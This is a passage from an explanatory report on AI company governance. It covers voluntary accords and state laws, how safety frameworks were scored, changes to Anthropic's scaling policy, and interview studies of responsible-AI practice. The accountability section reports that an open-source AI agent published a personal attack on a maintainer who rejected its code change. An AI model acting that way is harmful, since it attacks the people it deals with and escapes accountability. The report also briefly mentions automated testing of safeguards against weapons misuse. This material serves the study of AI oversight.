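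The accord resembles the three lines model but lacks one line and adds an outside auditor. Its internal checkers are close to internal auditors, but it has no obvious place for a chief risk officer who challenges the researchers before a test begins. It is stricter on outside auditing than Commitment 8, which lets companies decide when outside assurance is appropriate. The rest of the code requires independent evaluations of models, though the Dutch organisation ALLAI sees potential loopholes in these requirements (ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*).

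No agency enforces the accord, and breaking it carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text allows for later laws or regulations, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

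The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Role required | Evidence required | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Commitments 8 and 9 | Holders of four responsibilities, including a separate risk executive in the standard arrangement | Safety framework and incident reports for the AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the Act |
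| AI Act, Article 17 | Management and staff with defined duties | Written policies, procedures and instructions | Mostly national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Left to the company | Published framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Left to the company | Published framework, incident reports | New York's attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
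| White House Accord | Internal checkers, outside auditor or evaluator, board committee | Reports to the board committee | None | None |

Companies could decline to sign the texts that describe roles most clearly. The American state laws have enforceable penalties but let each company define the roles.

### The case for and against voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments are quicker than laws. The companies signed the accord about two months after the first of the summer's incidents became public, whereas the EU adopted Article 17 in 2024 and will not apply it until the end of 2027. Voluntary commitments can also reach companies that resist regulation. Meta, for example, rejected the EU code but signed the accord. They are also easier to correct, which matters because nobody has shown which governance structure works best for AI, and a statute that prescribed one in detail might choose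 the wrong one.

A voluntary text can also ask for more than companies already do. CSET judged in 2025 that the EU chapter went far beyond industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it. ALLAI complains that the drafters relied heavily on existing company practices. Both can be right, because the drafters could borrow the form of companies' frameworks and still demand more than most of them contained.

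The main objection to voluntary promises is that a company can break them when keeping them becomes expensive, which is when they matter. Competition over release dates puts pressure on every signatory at once, and a company that delays cannot be sure that the others will. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes the same argument about safety culture in general. A promise to the White House may be harder to break than one in a company blog post, but it depends on whether the president, who wants the companies to move fast, stays interested.

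Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, The Future Society and two other campaign groups argued that even the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The public sees less than the regulator does because, according to CSET, signatories of the code need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. ALLAI adds that the companies decide which systemic risks are "acceptable".

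Voluntary commitments may also delay stronger rules by giving politicians a reason to say that no more is needed. Sacks's reaction to the accord suggests that this is a real danger, while Amodei's suggests that a signatory can want both voluntary commitments and stronger rules. Voluntary commitments can still lead to law, as they did when SB 53 required companies to follow the safety frameworks they had begun publishing voluntarily. Congress could likewise make the accord's four layers legally binding.

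On balance, the accord is more useful as a draft of a law than as a protection. The signatories could make it more credible without waiting for Congress if each published the name of its outside auditor, the members of its board committee and the number of problems still unfixed after six months.

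## What AI companies' published policies say and how reviewers score them

California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the wording of those frameworks can have legal consequences. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish such frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve had done so. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but not published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise.

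### Who decides on risk at six companies

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. For the other five companies, the table is based on the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The companies may have revised these since.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who advises or challenges | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|
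| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, and usually outside experts, comment on each risk report | Every approved risk report, with the staff's comments |
| OpenAI | The company's "Leadership" | Safety Advisory Group, a standing internal committee | Whatever the board's safety committee asks for |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not specified | Unnamed governance bodies review changes to the framework |
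| Meta | A leadership team | Outside experts "where relevant" | Little or nothing specified |
| Microsoft | Senior executives with delegated authority | Chief Responsible AI Officer, internal auditors | Little or nothing specified |
| xAI | Unclear | Possibly outside reviewers and staff surveys | Little or nothing specified |

Only Anthropic gives a single risk officer a detailed list of duties. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources, interprets the policy, and receives reports of violations. These duties are a lot for one person, and they mix jobs that the three lines model keeps separate. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second. The officer and the chief executive decide together, and the policy has no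 rule for disagreements between them. Because the officer is an employee, the chief executive would probably prevail.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on what a model can do and what risk remains after safeguards, then makes recommendations. The company's leaders can accept the remaining risk against the group's advice, or decide without consulting it. The group can therefore slow a release by persuading people, but only the leaders or the board can stop one.

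An Anthropic employee who thinks a release is unwise has no formal appeal, though the employee's comments on the risk report do go to the board. Employees can also report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, but this channel does not cover a bad decision that followed the procedure. At least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer receives these reports, and a director receives complaints about the officer. The board gets a summary every quarter.

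Microsoft also offered anonymity and protection from retaliation in its 2025 framework, and xAI promised to protect staff who warned government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold them to that purpose. It began with five trustees from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and its rules are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Its main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. In 2025, it appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

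The policy also gives the trust several powers over safety:

- It receives each approved risk report, the decisions based on it and the staff's comments.
- Together with the board, it must approve a report in advance if the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models create anyway.
- It can demand an outside review of any report, and it approves the choice of reviewers.
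- The company consults it on changes to the policy, but the board decides.

In ordinary cases, the trust learns of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. If the trustees thought a release reckless, they could ask for an outside review, but the policy gives them no power to delay the release in the meantime, and their main leverage is over who sits on the board.

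In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, reviews the prospectus that Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public. He concludes that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He describes the trust as a body for good governance in general, with no particular focus on AI safety.

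The trust gained its powers over outside review only in April 2026. The policy's changelog records that change but no use of those powers.

### OpenAI's safety committee and foundation

OpenAI's written policy provides a stronger check. Its 2025 framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee access to the company's safety processes and lets it demand reports from the leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Of the twelve companies Stelling and colleagues studied, only the South Korean internet company Naver gave its board a comparable role.

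Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted that month, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

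The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but may only observe meetings of the company's board. This separation is useful because someone who helped set the sales targets might be reluctant to stop a product. But the two boards began with almost the same members, so the foundation's board members would often be overseeing themselves.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, before this structure existed. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The directors had clear legal authority to replace him, but they could not keep the company together without him. A committee that halted an important release might face the same problem, particularly if the value of employees' shares depended on the release.

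### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They adapted practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking into 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the overall score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

On each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the matter, 25% that it gives limited information, and 75% that it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the other three groups, and two more then checked the results for consistency. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, scored 90% as an advisory committee but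 only 50% as a challenge to management, because the company's leaders can bypass it.

| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
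| Median | 18% | 20% |

Anthropic came first only because of its governance score. On the other three groups alone, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, did surprisingly well for a firm that few would name among the leaders. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and advisers who know the marking scheme can presumably help a company meet it.

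Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The companies did much worse on independent checks. Only G42 clearly described a management committee dedicated to risk. Eight companies scored 0% for an executive risk officer, and seven, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, with 50%, but its framework didn't make clear whether the auditors would examine the risks of its AI models or only whether staff had followed procedure.

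A company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, nearly four times the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt practices that already exist, since banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. For risk analysis, the equivalent figure is only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. This reading is fair, although they acknowledge that companies with less capable models can more easily make generous promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

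Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA led with 75% for regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of danger, and attention to risk in daily work. Scores for speaking up varied much more. Anthropic and G42 earned 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, OpenAI 25%, and most of the others 10% or less. These scores measure promises such as anonymous channels and protection from retaliation. In the workplace studies, the most dependable predictor of injuries was whether workers believed that management cared about safety, and no published policy can show what employees believe.

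### What the scores leave out

Scores partly reflect how clearly a policy is written. METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, has published a template that anyone may copy, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It includes sections on allocating responsibility, providing resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. METR warns that it does not consider the example state of the art. A company could quickly raise its score by copying these sections into its own framework, without appointing anybody. The template is still useful, because a company that wants to improve has to write its rules down.

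Scores can also underrate a company. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that reviewed risk. The next version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and the company's score for advice and challenge fell. The councils may have carried on as before, in which case the company became less transparent but no less careful. Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may underrate companies that do more than they publish, but reply that the public needs commitments it can check. That is a good argument for publishing more, but it does not make the score a measure of safety.

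The study also scores whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that models would reach it too late, or for promising an outside audit even if the auditor it hires knows little about AI. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little.

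The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies on more than 30 indicators in six areas, including safety research and the documents released with each model. Like the SaferAI study, the winter 2025 edition ranks Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But it puts Google DeepMind clearly above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead. They explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". A company with good researchers and a vague policy will therefore do better in the index than in the SaferAI study. Neither assessment includes much information about what happens inside a company.

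It is even harder to tell from a document whether a company will keep a promise when doing so becomes a burden. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite committing to share its evaluation results. Yet xAI was among the higher-scoring companies on risk culture and speaking up.

Anthropic disclosed smaller lapses in 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the danger minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. That explanation is plausible, and the company deserves credit for admitting the lapses, but outsiders can't know whether there were others. Breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy also wouldn't necessarily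 break California's law, because Anthropic deals with its legal obligations in separate documents.

### How commitments weaken

Two companies revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to alerting law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind removed several precise thresholds. One had applied to AI that doubled the pace of progress compared with 2020–2024, but the new version refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The new version also lets the company consider how little risk its model adds to that of competitors' models.

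Companies can have good reasons for such changes, since an early threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made the changes because it had learned something or because it found a promise inconvenient.

Anthropic publishes a changelog, which shows that it has strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. In April 2026 the trust gained its powers over outside review. In July the company stopped giving unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and guaranteed them to only 200 employees, citing sensitive information and its growth. Other staff still receive a lightly redacted version.

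### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The largest change to any of these policies came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if others don't.

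Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument has some merit, but every competitor can make it, and if they all do, none will stop.

Even when nobody paused, the old promise gave a company a strong reason to finish its safeguards on time, because it would have to stop if they were late. Anthropic hopes to keep some of this pressure by publishing a list of safety goals and grading its own progress on them. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap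 Updates* records it as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. That is encouraging, but the company now faces only embarrassment if it misses a goal.

The change was also less abrupt than it first appears, because the previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival developed a dangerous model without equivalent ones. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had clauses that measured risk partly against other companies' models or safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could make one company's lower standards the baseline for the rest.

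Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
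- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the case that worries most people, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, the policy lets Anthropic go ahead, but the board and the trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision. A clarification in April added that the company also remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

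In return, the new policy requires Anthropic to explain itself more often. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes this as a way for the company to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. That information would be valuable, but the public may find it hard to take a warning seriously from a company that carries on regardless.

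Anthropic must get outside review of the reports only if the trust asks for it, or if a highly capable model is involved and the public version leaves out important information. An outside firm separately reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. This may catch mistakes, but it does not replace independent review because Claude is Anthropic's own AI model.

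### The statement against Anthropic and the company's answer

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (*AISN #86*, 2026), the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led the effort and gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Several others run AI companies, so not all the signatories are disinterested.

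Anthropic's February rewrite did weaken its policy, but it is unfair to say the company did this quietly. Stelling and colleagues single out the rewrite as a change that the company explained at length in public, unlike the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. The accusation that Anthropic is racing has better support. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

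Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already defended the company's record in October. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled by China. Anthropic had also offered outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

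Twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026) set out a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a leading company can get its competitors to adopt better practices, because they copy whatever helps it recruit staff. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, but he wants laws that would limit the speed of development and require embedded evaluators. His recruitment argument is plausible for practices that are cheap and attractive to employees, but it is less convincing for a long delay, because the company would lose customers to the competitors it wants to influence.

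*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that, in the same essay, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had therefore voluntarily done something close to what it had refused to promise in February. But the pause leaves the company free to build stronger models and use them internally, where, according to its own policy, much of the risk from automated research lies. The pause also came without a new version of the policy. July's version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, so the company can presumably lift the pause when it likes. Even so, holding back products less than two weeks after selling shares to the public is better evidence that Anthropic will bear a cost for safety than any wording in its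 policy.

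## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys can reveal what published policies don't, such as whether staff had enough time to test a model properly before its release. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies in which researchers asked practitioners about their work. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on requirements such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Most of the studies concentrate on engineers, designers and responsible AI specialists. They less often cover executives, lawyers and purchasing staff, who also influence what a company builds.

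The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that dealt directly with people in industry. The field grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26. Only three papers observed and questioned people as they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments.

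About 80% of the papers in the review included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. A later passage puts the American share at 38.42%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the US comes first on either count. Findings from one country may not apply in another. For example, one study found that Germany's tradition of works councils had helped establish ethical frameworks in companies, and few American employees have anything similar.

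Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. One of them, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote the report that introduced Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit for measuring bias, and the review describes growing use of such toolkits. That is a reason to treat the review's positive findings with some caution, but the review as a whole is not favourable to large technology companies.

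### What interviews can reveal

Interviews are a good way to uncover habits and pressures that aren't in any written policy. In the closed-network test described earlier, an interviewer might learn that operators mute the night-time alert because it is usually a false alarm, or that the engineers' bonus depends on finishing by Friday. A few such conversations could explain how a well-designed barrier fails, but they could not show how many companies have operators who mute alerts, or whether a model has ever escaped because of it.

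The same limit applies to two of the review's counts. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible AI too little support. These counts show how often researchers hear the complaints, not the share of companies where they are justified. Researchers also tend to ask people about their difficulties, so some complaints are to be expected.

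People who volunteer for studies of responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues. Many researchers also recruit through their own contacts, who may resemble one another. Confidentiality makes it safer for staff to criticise their managers, but it usually prevents readers from identifying the company or checking an account against the company's records. Two studies may describe the same team without anyone knowing.

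### Awareness has grown faster than expertise

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. In later studies, most participants could say why these things mattered. Much of this evidence comes from different people at different times, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

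Regulation seems to have contributed to practitioners' attention to privacy. European practitioners often traced their familiarity with privacy to the EU's data protection law, and privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank principles. However, in a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues, the general public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than practitioners did. A company that lets its staff choose which requirements matter may therefore neglect some that its users care about.

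Practitioners can know that fairness matters without knowing how to measure it. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2023 study found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. A model can often infer sex from other data, so the bias may remain and become harder to detect.

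Such mistakes are a problem for any scheme that relies on a named owner, because the owner may approve a test that they cannot interpret. Involving more departments does not easily solve this, because engineers struggle to explain test results to managers and lawyers, who struggle to turn policies into instructions that engineers can follow. Generative AI has made the problem harder, since a system that can write almost anything has no obvious list of outputs to check for fairness.

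### From volunteers to job titles

Early responsible AI work depended on enthusiasts. Some developers discovered biases by accident, and some teams assessed fairness in casual conversation. In one study, practitioners said they were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful bias.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, is from this period. The review cites its 2021 journal version as early evidence that the pursuit of profit and speed left responsible AI work short of resources. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), calls the employees who push for change "ethics entrepreneurs" and examines how they bear the risk individually. Deng and colleagues cite both studies for the finding that responsible AI jobs are often insecure.

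Later research confirms the shortage of resources. A 2023 study described responsible AI teams as severely understaffed. Work from 2024 and 2025 reports some improvement, but practitioners still see a large staffing gap between responsible AI and main development work. Many studies link the shortage to burnout among people who do more than their formal job. Companies depend less on volunteers now that they employ responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some have routine procedures for fairness testing, and a few count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. Counting documentation may be the most useful of these changes, because it rewards careful work that would otherwise take time from the tasks on which employees are assessed.

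The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Some of the newer studies interviewed fairness specialists, who will naturally describe more fairness testing than an engineer chosen at random. In finance, healthcare and human resources, which have long had relevant laws, studies found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

### Time, money and the power to decide

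Even a specialist with a secure job usually has to work to a product team's timetable. Practitioners told researchers that short deadlines reduced their tests for bias to superficial checks, and that managers resisted work that cost money or delayed a launch. Start-ups were the least able to do this work. Their employees often understood why they should test a model, but the company was struggling to survive.

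Advisory roles are more common than roles with the power to decide. A 2024 study proposed algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. Deng and colleagues found that such boards remain rare and often lack clear authority, money or any connection to the main development process. They recommend that companies explicitly assign responsibility for outcomes, with dedicated staff, the authority to make decisions and a way to escalate concerns. This recommendation is sensible and close to what the EU code of practice describes, but it is based on what practitioners say they lack, and hardly anyone has tested whether providing it reduces harm.

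Practitioners have found some arguments that persuade managers. Work on explaining a model's decisions gained support when employees could show that customers wanted it. Employees also appeal to the company's long-term reputation. The prospect of regulation persuades managers even before a law takes effect, especially in companies that already have a legal department. Appeals to profit are riskier, because a company that accepts them may keep only the practices that are profitable.

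The reviewers call a similar problem in regulation "symbolic compliance". They cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who studied how American companies responded to anti-discrimination law by expanding their personnel departments and procedures. Courts could treat these procedures as evidence of diligence even when the company's practices had not changed. An AI company could similarly appoint a risk committee, keep detailed minutes and still release every model on the date it had already chosen.

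### Employees who thought the rules did not apply

Studies of responsible AI tend to attract participants who already care about it, so they provide less evidence about everyone else. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) sought people outside that group at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI throughout its work. They observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions in 2023 and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists.

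The organisation had done much of what governance experts recommend. Its governance team wrote templates, broke the tasks into steps, trained the data scientists and coached them patiently. The data scientists mostly ignored the process. One skipped the sections of a template on fairness and validation, and another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings the governance team was invited to. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

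Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage contributes to this attitude. Reports of biased AI usually concern race or gender, so someone whose project involves neither may conclude that responsible AI doesn't apply to it. To illustrate what such a person might miss, they had a language model generate a story about software that schedules lift repairs. The software learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

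One study tested whether surprising stories about a participant's own project would get people to think harder. Among 29 practitioners, those who saw such stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who saw ordinary stories, and found about five times as many new categories of harm. That is a large effect for a small intervention. But the study measured how much attention people gave to harms, not whether their products became safer, and nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts beyond the session. Stories chosen for surprise and severity might also lead a team to spend its limited time on dramatic but unlikely harms.

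The observations come from one organisation, which did not allow recording, so the researchers relied on their notes. Three of them also worked on the larger review, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement from a separate group would be. Even so, watching people at work has an advantage over interviewing them, because an employee might well have told an interviewer that fairness was important whether or not it affected their work.

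### The provider, the compliance department or nobody

Employees who think the rules apply may still disagree about whose job it is to follow them. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose employers used AI in their core business. They worked in areas such as cybersecurity, data analysis, marketing and customer support. None was a machine learning engineer, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks, so their views are better evidence about organisations that adopt AI than about laboratories that create it.

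Three of the 15 participants held the provider or developer of an AI system accountable for it. Some of the non-technical staff thought responsibility lay with outside providers or their own compliance department. Others thought that so many organisations were involved in development that it had become unclear who was responsible, and ten wanted responsibilities to be defined more clearly. Some described departments that regarded compliance as paperwork and expected another department to do it. A few companies had responded by setting up committees with members from several departments.

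The EU's AI Act settles part of this disagreement. As McCormack and colleagues point out, it gives primary responsibility to the provider that builds or modifies a system and puts it on the market. But an organisation that uses a high-risk system also has duties, including human oversight. Ten of the interviewees felt that they had to take outside suppliers' compliance on trust. Even a visit to a supplier's offices would not show them whether it followed its own rules.

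One senior data analyst's account suggests that how decision-makers are rewarded and held accountable can matter more than whether responsibility is clear. In sectors such as finance and insurance, the analyst explained, staff may notice that a model is biased and present senior managers with several versions that differ in bias and profitability. The managers then choose mainly by their financial targets. It is clear who made the decision, but the managers are rewarded for profit and may never have to explain the bias to anyone outside the company.

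Interviewees also described bonuses that depended on obtaining compliance certificates, which gave staff a reason to do the minimum, or even lie, to pass. Interviews are well suited to finding such an incentive, since few documents would reveal it, but a sample of 15 people is too small to show how often staff act on it.

### Whether accountability can be impossible

These studies mostly treat unclear responsibility as a fault that better organisation could correct. In their work on nominal responsibility, Nguyen and colleagues argue that this view is sometimes mistaken. They argue that institutions have to create the position of the person held responsible, much as they create the position of company director, which no one holds through expertise alone.

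Now suppose that nobody in a particular arrangement can explain the conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that accountability then has nothing to attach to. More effort within the same arrangement will not help, although a different arrangement might. They identify 20 conditions that can produce such a gap and place them on a scale, which runs roughly as follows:

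| How achievable accountability is | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable with existing measures | Several teams in one company share a duty, so nobody answers for it | Assign the duty clearly and keep track of who did what |
| Achievable if the arrangement changes | Companies profit from avoiding accountability | Penalties that exceed the profit, or new liability rules |
| Unachievable | People blame the AI system itself, which cannot understand or experience punishment | Make a person liable regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use |

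Nguyen and colleagues' main example is OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-looking identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Hundreds of people had contributed to OpenClaw, whose licence disclaims all liability. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in the case.

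Someone who believes that clear roles are enough could reply that nobody had assigned any roles here. If the law required every agent to have a registered operator, the victim would know who to question. The operator might be unable to explain why the model produced those words, but could explain why it was allowed to publish without review. The reply is good, and Nguyen and colleagues can accept most of it, because such a law would change the arrangement. They are right that an AI system cannot answer for itself, but this matters less than it first appears, because the software doesn't need to feel remorse if a person must answer for using it.

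Making the operator pay regardless of fault is only a partial substitute. It compensates the victim and gives operators a reason to be careful, but an operator can pay without explaining anything.

Assigning roles works least well across company boundaries. A company can decide which of its teams must check a model, but it cannot give duties to a supplier without a contract, or to a stranger who downloads its software. Interviewees raised this problem about as often as confusion within one organisation, with 24 coded passages against 23. One engineer imagined developers acting like an aircraft manufacturer that blames its supplier, saying "I am just using someone else's component."

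Another interviewee asked whether developers remain accountable for a model after it has been learning from new data for six months. A company can name a new owner when the system goes into use, but that person must also be able to find out what has changed.

Even inside one company, clear roles are necessary but not enough. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had a governance team with defined tasks, but its data scientists still treated the process as optional. The senior managers in the analyst's account had the responsibility and the power to act on it. In both cases, nobody had the standing and the will to ask for an explanation, and giving a bad one had no consequences.

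The evidence for the theory has obvious limits. Nguyen and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned unaccountability, so they were bound to find papers that considered it important. The 27 interviews came from a broader project that was not designed to cover every condition, and one researcher coded all the transcripts, though the team discussed the results. They also acknowledge that OpenClaw is unusually autonomous, which probably raised the number of conditions they found. These limits do not refute the argument, which is mainly about concepts, but they mean that nobody knows how many companies work in arrangements where accountability is unattainable, or how many say they do because it is convenient.

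### Surveys about raising concerns at AI companies

Very little of this research was done inside the companies that build the most capable models. Most of the studies in the review are about older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where haste and high stakes may create different problems. The main obstacle is access, because a company worried about secrecy has little reason to let outside researchers attend its meetings.

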